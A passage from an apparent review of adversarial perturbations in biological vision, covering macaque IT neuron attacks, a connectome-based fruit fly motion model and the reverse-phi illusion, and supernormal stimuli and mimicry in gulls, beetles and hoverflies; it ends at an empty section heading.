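Guo and colleagues found their result paradoxical, because primate vision seems robust, yet the neurons it relies on are easy to disturb. They suggest that recognition may be less robust than people think, or that some later mechanism corrects the errors.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox. One would arise only if a few neurons carried each category, so that disturbing one of them changed what the animal saw. They assume the monkey still saw a dog, in which case the category must depend on many neurons together. They argue that a system can be robust even if its individual units are not, so one can't infer anything about perception from the recordings.

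A simple calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose the brain judges a category by the average response of $N$ neurons, and a small perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can move any one of them by $\epsilon g$. An attack on the average can move it by

$$\frac{\epsilon g}{\sqrt{N}} \text{ if each neuron is sensitive to an unrelated pixel pattern,} \qquad \epsilon g \text{ if all share one pattern}$$

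The average of 10,000 neurons could be a hundred times harder to move than a single neuron, or just as easy. Guo and colleagues measured something close to $g$. Their result is compatible with both very robust and fragile perception, so Lonnqvist and colleagues are right that it doesn't imply fragile perception. But their comment doesn't show that perception is robust, because its case for robustness assumes that the monkey was not fooled, which nobody tested.

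The behavioural evidence suggests that perception is more robust than single sites, but not hugely so. Yuan and colleagues altered faces to target a pattern across 22 neurons, and these changed monkeys' choices about half the time at an L2 norm of about 15. This doesn't prove that those neurons caused the choices, because the altered faces may have looked more like monkeys to every part of the visual system. But the monkeys' answers did change at a budget only a few times larger than the one that overrode the sites' preferences. Perturbations from robust networks began to draw people to the attacker's category at a budget of about 9. None of these attacks should have worked if judging by many neurons made perception a hundred times more robust than single sites.

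Electrical stimulation tests the link between neurons and perception more directly, because it changes the neurons' activity without changing the picture. In *Model-guided microstimulation steers primate visual behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) passed small currents through electrodes in the IT cortex of two macaques. The monkeys saw pictures from a sequence that gradually changed one image into another, and chose which of the two images each picture looked more like. A network whose units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex predicted which electrode and which sequence would bias the monkeys' choices most.

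In the first experiment, the predicted effects of stimulation correlated with the real ones (0.58 and 0.53 in the two monkeys), but stimulation did not significantly shift choices overall. The second experiment used only one monkey because the other's implant was failing. Stimulation did significantly shift that monkey's choices overall (p = 0.043), but the predictions no longer matched the results (a correlation of 0.09). The experimenters also had no time to compare their chosen electrodes with random ones.

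The study offers weak evidence that activity at one place in IT cortex can bias a choice. Even stronger evidence wouldn't contradict Lonnqvist and colleagues, because a current excites a small population of neurons around the electrode, and neighbouring neurons tend to have similar preferences. Pictures from the middle of a sequence are also ambiguous, so the answer is easier to change than when the picture plainly shows a dog. Mehrer and colleagues mention a more vivid case from earlier work, in which a patient with epilepsy saw faces superimposed on whatever was in view when doctors stimulated a face-selective part of the cortex. That area is much larger than one recording site, which also fits the view that perception depends on many neurons together.

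### Moving a population in a chosen direction

An attack on one site doesn't show what happens to its neighbours. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), whose group had earlier used robust networks to study people, tried to control several sites at once in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They recorded from about ten sites at a time in three macaques. On the first day they measured responses to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the sites and used it to alter a new set of photographs, which they showed the monkey the next day.

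The responses of $n$ sites to a picture can be treated as a point in a space with $n$ dimensions. A perturbation moves that point by some vector $\Delta$. The experimenters chose a direction $u$ in advance, such as "raise site 3 and leave the rest alone", and split the measured movement into two parts:

$$\text{intended shift} = \Delta \cdot u \qquad\qquad \text{side effect} = \frac{\|\Delta - (\Delta \cdot u)\,u\|}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

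They rescaled the responses so that one unit is a standard deviation of the population's normal responses to photographs. A site's responses usually span about four standard deviations from weakest to strongest. Dividing the side effect by $\sqrt{n-1}$ gives an average per dimension, so a perturbation that moved the population in a random direction would have an intended shift and a side effect of about the same size.

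In one set of trials, they raised the firing rate of each of three sites in turn and tried to leave the other six in the group unchanged. The three increases averaged 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations. The first site normally fired between 54 and 294 times a second and averaged 514 on the altered pictures. The third reached 152, still inside its normal range of 27 to 164. The other sites usually changed little. In terms of the calculation above, these sites can't all be sensitive to the same pixel pattern. This supports the idea that attacks on single neurons have little effect on the rest of the population, although the experimenters had designed the perturbations to spare the other sites and had favoured sites whose responses were weakly correlated.

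The main experiments used directions that involved several sites. The average intended shift was 2.7 standard deviations, 2.6 times as large as the side effect. Averaging the responses to many pictures before measuring raised the ratio to 4.9, because the side effects pointed in different directions on different pictures and partly cancelled. The cancellation would matter if later brain areas combine signals over a second or two.

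The ratio of 2.6 overstates how precise the control was. The side effect is an average of about one standard deviation in each dimension other than the intended one. Ten sites give nine such dimensions, so the total unintended movement is √9 times larger, or about three standard deviations, which is slightly more than the intended shift. The choice of directions also improved the average. In three of the four main experiments, eight of the ten directions were those the model predicted would be easiest, and only the fourth sampled directions evenly.

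The model predicted fairly well which directions would be easier, but it consistently overestimated the shifts in the monkeys' neurons. It also predicted that no single perturbation would work on every photograph, so the experimenters had to design a new one for each. Lowering a site's activity was harder than raising it.

In a final demonstration, they reproduced the MIT logo in neural activity. They divided the logo into 11 columns and treated each column as a target pattern for six sites. The pictures used to produce these patterns were parts of ordinary scenes, shown in sequences that imitated a person looking around. The logo was recognisable in the averaged recordings.

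Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by looking at them. The formula they optimised limited the side effects but not the size of the perturbation, so the study doesn't show how large a shift a perturbation of a given size can cause. They also didn't test what the monkeys perceived. They suggest that many different states of IT cortex may correspond to the same percept, which would let neurons' activity change a lot without the animal noticing. Lonnqvist and colleagues' argument depends on something similar. Ten sites are too few to test it, since Gaziv and colleagues estimate that IT cortex has about ten million neurons.

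### Robust and standard networks as guides to neurons

Yuan and colleagues used a standard network to predict neurons' responses, while the two later teams used robust ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that using a robust network may be why they could control neurons with far smaller perturbations than in earlier work. Their attacks also benefited from six days of refitting, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Other researchers have compared the two kinds of network directly.

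McNeal and Ratan Murty did so with their models of human brain scans. For each model, they worked out its local coding axis, the pattern of pixel changes that moves the predicted brain response fastest. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are two models' axes, each scaled to length 1, the overlap

$$|v_A \cdot v_B|$$

is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. Between standard models it was close to zero, which fits the failure of their perturbations to transfer. At most one of two such models can have the brain's axis, and quite possibly neither does. Robust models had more in common with one another.

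McNeal and Ratan Murty then let each perturbation grow until it changed the model's own prediction by a fixed amount. Robust models required larger perturbations, which changed the pictures in meaningful ways. A perturbation meant to raise the response of a face-selective area made a picture more face-like, and one for a scene-selective area turned people into background. Random noise of equal size had much less effect, so size alone doesn't seem to explain why these perturbations transferred better. But a fairer control would have been a standard model's perturbation enlarged to the same size.

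*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of network on neurons in macaques. The experimenters recorded from face-selective regions of IT cortex and fitted two models to the responses, one based on a standard ResNet-50 and one on a robust version. For many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well. The experimenters then picked the five most reliable sites and ten starting photographs. For each site, they used each model to turn every photograph into a series of 11 pictures whose predicted responses rose in even steps from low to high. The next day they showed the series to the monkey.

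| Monkey | Correlation between intended and real responses, robust model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The robust model was much better than the standard model at controlling the neurons' responses, although the two had seemed equally good at predicting them. Its images mostly strengthened or weakened the outlines of faces, while the standard model's images altered textures such as hair and fur.

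The size of the changes in each series depended on a model's predicted responses rather than a fixed limit. A standard model usually predicts a large response to a small change, so its pictures may have differed less from the originals and given the neurons less to respond to. Prince and colleagues' second test is less open to this objection because both models made predictions about the same pictures, which were designed so that one model predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. A standard model's predictions can therefore be badly wrong for pictures designed to exploit its quirks, even if they are accurate for ordinary photographs.

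In a conference abstract, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, Wang (2025) reports that the group has since extended the comparison to five macaques and ten networks. The recordings also covered two earlier visual areas, V3 and V4. Most of the networks again predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well, and the adversarially trained ones again steered the neurons best. This was true of both a convolutional network and an attention-based one, so the advantage seems to come more from the training than from the architecture. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines mathematically how a model can predict neurons well and still fail to control them.

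## An attack and an illusion in a model of the fruit fly's visual system

The networks that guided the attacks on macaques were trained on photographs and then fitted to recordings from a few neurons. For the fruit fly *Drosophila*, researchers can instead build a network from a connectome, a map of the neurons in the fly's visual system and the connections between them, and attack it like any other network. Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) attacked such a network in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* and linked their attack to reverse-phi, a motion illusion that fools both people and living flies.

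### Motion that appears to run backwards

When a pattern of dots moves right across a grey screen in small jumps, and every dot switches between black and white at each jump, people usually see the pattern move left. The psychologist Stuart Anstis described this illusion in 1970. Anstis Lab's *Reverse Phi* demonstrates it with two movies of dots rotating clockwise. In one of them, the dots alternate between black and white and appear to rotate anticlockwise.

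Oluk, Pavan and Kafaligonul (2016), in *Rapid Motion Adaptation Reveals the Temporal Dynamics of Spatiotemporal Correlation*, measured the effect in 15 people using moving stripes. The participants saw ordinary motion in its true direction on more than 95% of trials, and saw reverse-phi motion backwards only about 5 percentage points less often. That second rate may be slightly high for people in general, because only those who saw the reversal on more than 75% of trials could enter the main experiment. Oluk and colleagues also describe evidence from macaques, but it comes from neurons rather than behaviour. Reverse-phi motion excites cells in the macaque visual cortex that respond most to motion in the opposite direction.

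Flies turn with a moving scene, as if to hold it still. Tuthill, Chiappe and Reiser (2011), in *Neural correlates of illusory motion perception in Drosophila*, tethered ten flies in front of moving stripes and compared the beats of their left and right wings to see which way they were trying to turn. When the stripes reversed contrast as they jumped, which produces the reverse-phi illusion, the flies turned against the motion. When the contrast changed between jumps instead, the flies turned with the motion again, so flicker alone doesn't explain the reversal.

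Leonhardt, Meier and colleagues (2017), in *Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly*, found the same reversal in flies walking on a floating ball. When they silenced T4 and T5, two groups of neurons that detect motion at each point in the fly's view, the flies walked at normal speed but no longer turned in response to either kind of motion.

Reverse-phi fits the definition of an adversarial example only loosely. Its changes from black to white are too large for a meaningful perturbation budget, and it isn't always clear that the answer is wrong. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows that for regular stripes, flipping the contrast is the same as shifting the pattern by half its period, apart from an overall flicker. Stripes that repeat every 30 degrees and jump 4 degrees right while flipping have therefore moved either 19 degrees right or 11 degrees left. An observer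 who sees leftward motion has picked the shorter jump. Random dots have no such regularity, so this reasoning doesn't justify every reversal.

### Two sensors and a change of sign

The standard explanation comes from a motion detector that Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed in 1956 after studying a weevil. It multiplies the earlier signal at one point by the present signal at a neighbouring point, does the same in the other direction, and subtracts. Garcia-Duran and colleagues adapted this to approaching objects, whose images expand outwards. Each pair consists of an inner sensor $i$ and an outer neighbour $j$. With $C_i(t)$ for the brightness at sensor $i$ minus the average over all sensors, and $\tau$ for the delay, the correlation is

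$$g(\tau) = \big\langle C_i(t-\tau)\,C_j(t) - C_j(t-\tau)\,C_i(t) \big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over times and pairs. A positive value indicates expansion and a negative one contraction.

A simple example has one pair of sensors, two moments and a delay of one step. A bright spot counts as +1, a dark spot as −1 and the background as 0.

| What happens | Inner sensor, then and now | Outer sensor, then and now | $g$ |
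|---|---|---|---|
| A bright spot moves outwards | +1, 0 | 0, +1 | (+1)(+1) − (0)(0) = +1 |
| A dark spot moves outwards | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | (−1)(−1) − (0)(0) = +1 |
| A bright spot moves inwards | 0, +1 | +1, 0 | (0)(0) − (+1)(+1) = −1 |
| A spot moves outwards and turns from bright to dark | +1, 0 | 0, −1 | (+1)(−1) − (0)(0) = −1 |

The last two rows give the same result, so a system that relied on $g$ alone could not tell them apart. The table also accounts for the control with flicker between jumps. If the spot darkens before it moves, both signals are −1 when the detector compares them, so their product is positive.

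In real flies, T4 neurons respond to brightening and T5 neurons to darkening. If the two pathways were completely separate, nothing would multiply a bright signal by a dark one. In simulations, Leonhardt and colleagues reproduced the illusion by letting each pathway keep a slight sensitivity to steady brightness. Unlike the simple detector, their model also predicted that at high speeds, flies watching wide stripes turn in the true direction again. The cause may be different in people. *Reversed Phi and the “Phenomenal Phenomena” Revisited* (Rogers, Anstis and colleagues, 2019) proposes an explanation based on spatial smoothing of the image.

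### FlyNet and the collision task

FlyNet, the network that Garcia-Duran and colleagues attacked, comes from a model that Janne Lappalainen and colleagues published in 2024. It has 45,669 model neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome fixes which neurons connect and by how many synapses. Training adjusts only 734 numbers: a time constant and a resting level for each of 65 cell types, and a strength for each of 604 kinds of connection. Lappalainen's team trained the model to estimate motion in scenes from an animated film. The training used no recordings from flies, but many of the model's neurons came to respond much as real ones do.

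No trained version had the right tuning in every type of T4 and T5 neuron, so Garcia-Duran and colleagues took the version that performed best on the film and replaced its settings for one faulty cell type with those from the second-best version.

In the collision task, a sphere or cube approaches for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and either hits the observer or narrowly misses. FlyNet receives the brightness at 721 points on a hexagonal grid. It models only motion detection, while a real fly has further neurons that recognise an approaching object and trigger an escape. The experimenters added a small trained network in place of these neurons. It takes the activity of 5,768 T4 and T5 neurons as input and outputs "hit" or "miss" at every moment. Another small network estimates the object's position and velocity from the same activity.

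### From a texture to a correlation

The attack altered the texture on the object's surface, a grid of 128 by 128 grey values, so the pattern grew with the object as it approached. This avoids the earlier dispute about whether an altered dog has become a crab, because painting a ball doesn't change whether it will hit you. Starting from a texture $X_0$ on an object that was going to hit, the experimenters looked for

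$$\min_X \; -\log p(\text{miss} \mid X) + 0.02\,\|X - X_0\|_2$$

The altered textures made the model miss collisions it had detected before, but they weren't subtle. In a related attack that started from a plain black object, the smallest textures that fooled the model on at least 80% of frames had an average L2 norm of 16.1. That is a root-mean-square change of about 32 levels on a 0–255 scale, across 16,384 values.

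Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested whether the model failed because the textures were unlike anything in its training data. They started from an adversarial texture and searched for the nearest one that restored the answer "hit". The restored textures were as far from the training textures as the adversarial ones, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the failure. However, the researchers measured distance by grey values, and two equally distant textures might not be equally unfamiliar input for the network. The model's estimates of position and velocity also recovered, which is more informative than the recovery of the answer because the search had aimed only at the answer.

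They then showed the model the reverse-phi illusion by taking objects with familiar textures and inverting their contrast at regular intervals. At each inversion, the probability of "hit" dropped sharply and the errors in position and velocity rose. The probability recovered between inversions.

To see whether the two disturbances were alike, the experimenters compared the activity of all the T4 and T5 neurons. Activity under the adversarial texture had a correlation of 0.874 with activity under reverse-phi, compared with 0.834 for the original texture. But the correlation was 0.864 for the restored texture, which didn't fool the model. The differences were statistically reliable but too small to show much about a shared cause.

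The correlation $g$ gives better evidence. Calculated with a delay of 80 milliseconds, it closely followed the errors in position and velocity as the texture changed from adversarial to restored. When the model was most badly fooled, $g$ was close to its value under reverse-phi. The experimenters then designed textures without using the network, by minimising $g$, and the model's probability of "hit" fell to about 0.3. Textures that maximised $g$ left the probability above 0.8, so optimising a texture does not in itself cause the drop.

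It may seem odd that a fixed texture can reverse $g$ without any flicker. Suppose evenly spaced light and dark bands pass the sensors at $f$ cycles per second, and the outer sensor's signal lags behind the inner one's by a phase $\phi$. For signals that vary smoothly between −1 and +1, the formula becomes

$$g = \sin(2\pi f\tau)\,\sin\phi$$

Wide, slow bands make both factors positive. With a delay of 80 milliseconds, the first factor turns negative when 6.25 to 12.5 cycles (pairs of one light and one dark band) pass each second. The second turns negative when the bands are too fine for the spacing of the sensors. A wagon wheel in a film seems to turn backwards for much the same reason. The optimised textures may work through either effect or both.

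These results show that lowering $g$ is enough to fool FlyNet. The textures designed on the network may also disturb it in other ways.

### Robustness and computing cost

Garcia-Duran and colleagues compared FlyNet with several artificial networks by averaging each one's accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes. The resource use shown below is for processing 100 frames.

| Network | Billions of operations | Accuracy under L2 attack | Accuracy under L∞ attack | Accuracy with random noise on the texture |
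|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyNet | 0.186 | 0.379 | 0.569 | 0.989 |
| CTRNN, with similar neurons but without the detailed wiring | 0.783 | 0.537 | 0.658 | 0.991 |
| sCTRNN, the same network cut to FlyNet's number of connections | 0.183 | 0.616 | 0.675 | 0.985 |
| A convolutional network that sees two frames at a time | 78.8 | 0.385 | 0.592 | 0.931 |
| RAFT, a high-performance motion network | 27,402 | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.986 |

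FlyNet used about 147,000 times fewer operations than RAFT, partly because RAFT received whole images of 416 by 416 pixels. FlyNet also performed well under flicker, jitter, fog and random noise. Its neurons respond gradually, which averages out changes that last only a frame. But it performed much worse under the designed attacks, and both networks without the fly's detailed wiring resisted every attack better.

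The cut-down network needed no more computation than FlyNet, so the reduction seems to come from having few connections rather than from which neurons they join. The cut-down network is an imperfect control because it had about 1.5 million trainable parameters, compared with FlyNet's 734, and the experimenters tested only one trained version of each network.

They also ranked the networks by dividing robustness by the logarithm of the number of operations. On ordinary disturbances such as fog, FlyNet scored higher than every other network except, in some cases, the cut-down one. But this score depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. FlyNet uses 0.186 billion operations, so counting in billions would make the logarithm negative, and FlyNet's score with it.

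### Fifty versions of one model

Dhawan examined the 50 trained versions of the 2024 model that FlyNet was made from and found large differences between them. With stripes that repeated every 30 degrees and moved at about 99 degrees per second, 46 of the 50 reversed direction under reverse-phi. At twice that speed, only 14 did. With stripes three times as wide, moving at about 20 degrees per second, only one did, although some versions also responded incorrectly to ordinary motion at that speed. In the flying flies that Tuthill and colleagues tested, the reversal was strongest at about 30 degrees per second, regardless of stripe width.

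Ordinary convolutional networks trained on the same film also reversed at some speeds, so the illusion doesn't depend on the fly's wiring. In another illusion, living flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeated gradients from dark to light, but none of the model's 50 versions reliably reported the motion that this turning implies.

Dhawan also attacked ten of the versions directly, adding perturbations to moving stripes until the model's output indicated the opposite direction. No attack succeeded at the highest contrast. At the other contrasts, success took an L∞ budget of 0.21 to 0.27 times the stripes' contrast, which is about half the amount by which the stripes depart from the average brightness. For convolutional networks, the budget was 0.13 to 0.25 times the contrast, and the larger networks were close to the fly model. Random noise of the same size never reversed the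 output of the fly model or the convolutional networks in 660 attempts.

The perturbations often failed to transfer even between versions with identical wiring. When each was just large enough to fool the version it was designed on, it fooled another version 15% of the time, compared with 61% at a fixed budget. A perturbation designed on one trained version may therefore depend on quirks that a living fly doesn't share. Textures designed on $g$ avoid this problem, but only if $g$ is close to what flies compute.

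### Living flies and other animals

Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested their textures only on models, and nobody appears to have shown them to living flies. They present the textures as a source of hypotheses for experiments. An obvious experiment would send two objects towards a fly on the same path, one with an adversarial texture and one with its restored counterpart, and count how often the fly escapes from each. If the model is right, the fly should escape less often from the object with the adversarial texture.

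There are two reasons to doubt that it would. FlyNet lacks the neurons that trigger escape, and the speeds differ. The image of an approaching object in the collision task expanded at up to 1,420 degrees per second. In walking flies watching wide stripes, the reversed turning peaked at about 64 degrees per second and gave way to turning in the true direction at higher speeds. An attack on the simple correlation may therefore lose its effect just before impact.

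Leaving aside mimicry and other deception that evolved in nature, no one seems to have tested adversarial inputs directly on animals other than primates. A limited search for experiments on mice, rats, pigeons, fish and insects found none in which anyone had used a network's gradients to design an attack and shown it to a living animal. Guo and colleagues refitted their model to a macaque's own neurons each day and attacked again. No one seems to have done the same for the fly, although researchers can already record from T4 and T5 neurons in living flies.

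## Mimics and exaggerated signals that fool animals

Biologists were studying supernormal stimuli and mimicry, both of which fool animals, long before anyone attacked a neural network. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated or artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural one. In mimicry, one species benefits because another mistakes it for something it resembles.

### Gull chicks and a striped rod

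An adult herring gull has a yellow beak with a red patch on the lower half, and a hungry chick pecks at the beak until the parent brings up food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported experiments in which they showed newly hatched chicks altered model heads. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, recounts that chicks pecked especially often at a head with a long, narrow beak. They pecked most at an object that barely resembled a gull, a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip.

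A more famous claim from Tinbergen's work, that chicks prefer a red patch to patches of other colours, did not match the data he published in 1948, in which chicks pecked more at a beak with a black patch. Tinbergen later blamed the design, which had presented the red patch more often than the others, and adjusted the figures. Carel ten Cate compared the original data with Tinbergen's later accounts and found that the accounts had come to differ from the data, according to an abstract reproduced in a blog post by Machteld (2013). The later accounts described an experiment that Tinbergen never did, in which every model was shown equally often.

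In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the original models. The chicks preferred red when they saw all the models equally often, but not when they saw red more often than the others, because they lost interest in it. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right. The result for the rod came from other experiments, so these findings don't affect it.

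Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that chicks like the rod because a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's beak from below, which makes the red patch look longer. Ross-Smith tested this explanation on lesser black-backed gulls, whose chicks also peck more at the rod than at a parent's beak, and found little support for it. The explanation also doesn't account for the white rings, or for why chicks of gull species without a red patch have supernormal preferences too. There was some evidence that chicks like the rod because it resembles food, since they tended to choose food that was red, thin or striped. But Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is a useless by-product of the chicks' nervous system.

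It is easy to see how such a by-product could arise. Suppose that a chick pecks more at whatever has a higher score

$$s = a \times \text{redness} + b \times \text{thinness} + c \times \text{contrast}$$

Positive weights on redness, thinness and contrast are enough for a chick to distinguish a beak from grass and pebbles. If nothing in the nest has more of these features than a beak, there is no selection against chicks whose score would keep rising for an object that did. In this respect the rod resembles a fooling image. Ross-Smith describes simple neural networks that developed preferences of this kind, even though the preferences served no purpose. Animals can also learn such preferences. If one colour brings a reward and a similar colour doesn't, an animal may come to respond most strongly to a third colour, which differs from the unrewarded colour more than the rewarded one does.

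The formula is too simple, though, because the effects of the parts do not just add up. In Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962), chicks pecked 7.1 times a minute at a beak without a head, 1.1 times at a head without a beak, and 19.2 times at the two together.

Hailman also found that exaggerating a signal may work on one gull species but not on a related one. Herring gull chicks peck more at a long, thin beak than at a normal one. But nine laughing gull chicks pecked at the long, thin beak 20.7 times a minute and at the normal one 26.8 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hailman warns that the studies used different methods and chicks of different ages.

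### Beetles on beer bottles

The Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* is about four centimetres long and a glossy golden brown. Males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males in Western Australia trying to mate with 375-millilitre beer bottles, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*.

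*The love that dared not speak its name* (KUNC, 2013) quotes Gwynne and Rentz's description of a test in which they placed four bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the entomologists removed it. One stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals. Beer did not attract them, because the bottles were long dry and the males did not gather at the opening. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz suggest that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and the light reflected from the small bumps on it, though six beetles are a small sample.

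Nobody designed the bottle to attract beetles, so it isn't strictly an adversarial example. The cuckoo chick is a closer counterpart. Ross-Smith describes its large, colourful mouth and intense begging calls as more stimulating to its foster parents than those of their own chicks, although some evidence suggests otherwise. These exaggerated signals benefit the cuckoo chick, so selection can strengthen them.

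### Hoverflies as pigeons see them

Many hoverflies have yellow and black stripes like a wasp's but no sting. This is Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species gains protection by resembling one that predators avoid. It works even when the resemblance is crude. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* (Chittka and Osorio, 2007) describes experiments from 1935 in which laboratory-raised birds at first eagerly attacked wasps, bees and their mimics. The birds soon learned to reject these insects, and after an encounter with a wasp they also avoided rather poor mimics.

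These mimics may look poor only to people. In *Imperfect Mimicry*, Dittrich, Gilbert and colleagues (1993) tested this by training pigeons on photographs of wasps and of flies that don't resemble wasps. Some pigeons earned food by pecking at the wasps and others by pecking at the flies. The experimenters then showed them hoverflies and counted the pecks. The pigeons ranked the hoverfly species by likeness to a wasp in roughly the order that people do, except that they treated the two most common species, which look like poor mimics to people, as very similar to wasps. A hoverfly's effectiveness as a mimic was also far from proportional to its measured similarity to a wasp, as a small increase in similarity could make it much more effective.

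Cuthill and Bennett (1993), in *Mimicry and the eye of the beholder*, objected that colour slides are made for human eyes and lack some of the colour information birds see, so the pigeons may not have seen what they would see in a real insect. Green, Gentle and colleagues (1999), in *Conditioning pigeons to discriminate naturally lit insect specimens*, therefore used dead insects in daylight, under a pecking key that let ultraviolet light through. Three of their five pigeons learned to tell wasps from flies, and agreed well on how wasp-like four hoverfly species were. But the follow-up did not retest the two surprising species. Only one of its four hoverfly species had been among the 11 species in the earlier experiment, and pigeons found it unlike a wasp both times.

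Later measurements make people's inability to see ultraviolet a less likely explanation. Taylor, Reader and Gilbert (2016), in *Hoverflies are imperfect mimics of wasp colouration*, found that wasps and hoverflies reflect very little ultraviolet and have no markings that are invisible to people. They calculated that birds could tell the insects' colours apart in almost every case.

### A neural network fitted to pigeons

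Bain, Rashed and colleagues (2007), in *The key mimetic features of hoverflies through avian eyes*, used a neural network to find out which features the pigeons had relied on. They measured 17 features in the photographs from 1993, such as antenna length, number of stripes and the colours of the abdomen. The network learned to tell wasps from ordinary flies, as the pigeons had, and a second formula converted its probability of "wasp" into a predicted number of pecks. A search program bred better and better combinations of features and settings, scoring each one by

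$$\text{fitness} = -\sum_{m=1}^{13} (\text{predicted pecks}_m - \text{observed pecks}_m)^2 - \omega \times (\text{number of features used})$$

The sum covers the 11 hoverfly species, the wasps and the ordinary flies. The constant $\omega$ penalises using many features, on the grounds that animals can process only a limited amount of information.

The fitted predictions accounted for 93% to 94% of the variation in pecking among pigeons rewarded for wasps, and 79% to 89% among those rewarded for flies. These figures overstate how well the method predicts pecking, because the program could choose among more than 130,000 sets of features to match only 13 numbers. When Bain and colleagues predicted each group from the others, the predictions accounted for 30% of the variation, or 56% when they excluded one species for which they had only one photograph.

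The most useful result is that pigeons rewarded for wasps seem to have looked mainly for stripes and coloured patches, while those rewarded for flies relied more on antenna length, head width and how the abdomen joins the thorax. If so, two pigeons with similar eyes can be fooled by different insects because they have learned different tasks. A difference in tasks may also explain part of the disagreement between pigeons and people, since a person judging whether a hoverfly is a good mimic is doing neither of the pigeons' tasks.

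### The same insects shown to birds, mantises and spiders

In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) created mimics that do not exist in nature by scanning real flies and wasps, blending the scans, and printing the results in coloured plastic. A 75% wasp print is three-quarters of the way from a particular fly to the common wasp in shape, colour, pattern and size. To people, the best prints look considerably more like the wasp than any living hoverfly does.

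Wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge searched for mealworms in dishes with a printed insect on each lid. During training, dishes with flies held a mealworm and dishes with wasps were empty. On the first day the birds showed no preference, but after three weeks 88% of the first 15 dishes opened at each feeder had flies on them. The experimenters then added dishes with the blended insects, all containing a mealworm, and recorded the order in which the birds opened the dishes. At first the birds chose the least wasp-like prints. After about ten days they were opening every kind of mimic significantly earlier than the wasps, including those that were 75% wasp.

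The experimenters showed prints from one of the same series to three kinds of invertebrate. The animals learned to associate the wasp with a firm prod instead of an empty dish.

| Predator | Training | Measure of protection | Least wasp-like print protected about as well as the wasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great tits | Three weeks of foraging | How late they opened the dish | None, even at 75% wasp |
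| Jumping spiders (9) | Six trials, with a prod after each one with a wasp | Fewer aggressive behaviours | 75% wasp |
| Mantises (8) | Six trials, with a prod for attacking a wasp | Delay before striking | 50% wasp |
| Crab spiders (50) | A prod with a wasp print, without practice trials | Fewer aggressive behaviours | 50% wasp, less clearly |

The percentage of wasp gives all four predators a common scale, much as a perturbation budget does for networks, and their sensitivities on it clearly differ. Mantises have limited colour vision, while jumping spiders see colour better and have very sharp eyesight, which may explain why the spiders were harder to fool. But the great tits also had weeks of practice and many more chances to learn, and a mistake lost them only a moment. Only eight mantises were tested, so failing to find a difference in their responses to two prints is weak evidence that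 they could not see one. Taylor and colleagues accept that nobody can fully equalise what such different animals stand to gain or lose.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the prints' colour, size, pattern and shape separately and showed them to 30 domestic chicks. The chicks attacked every print, but took a median of 1.28 seconds to reach a wasp and 0.86 seconds to reach a fly. Their hesitation over a mimic depended most on its colour, then on its size, and less on its pattern and shape. Size mattered even though the fly and the wasp differed in length by only two millimetres. A hoverfly with a wasp's colours and a fly's outline might therefore deter a chick while looking obviously like a fly to a person, who relies mainly on shape.

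### Avoiding a fly without mistaking it

A bird that leaves a hoverfly alone may not have mistaken it for a wasp. Suppose that eating a fly is worth $b$ to the bird, attacking a wasp costs it $c$, and an insect with a certain appearance is a wasp with probability $p$. Attacking pays only if

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,c, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

If a sting harms a bird nine times as much as eating a fly benefits it, the bird should avoid any insect with more than a 10% chance of being a wasp. The bird can therefore be right not to attack an insect even when it judges that the insect is probably a fly. A standard image classifier gives the most probable label regardless of how harmful a mistake would be.

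Gilbert (2005), in *The Evolution of Imperfect Mimicry*, describes an experiment with birds and altered mealworms that fits this reasoning. When the mimicked worms tasted very bad, the birds did not bother to distinguish them from the mimics, whether the bad-tasting worms were common or rare. The birds were able to tell the two apart, since they did so when the bad-tasting worms were common and tasted only slightly bad.

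This kind of caution doesn't explain why the pigeons in 1993 found two hoverflies so wasp-like, because they had no sting to fear. A more likely reason is that they had been trained only on wasps and ordinary flies. The great tits also began by generalising from what they knew, and became better at recognising mimics when they could find out what was under the lids. In a further experiment, where most of the new prints were blends or exaggerations of two wasp species, great tits became less selective over about ten days, perhaps because making the distinctions was no longer worth the effort.

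### Selection and gradients

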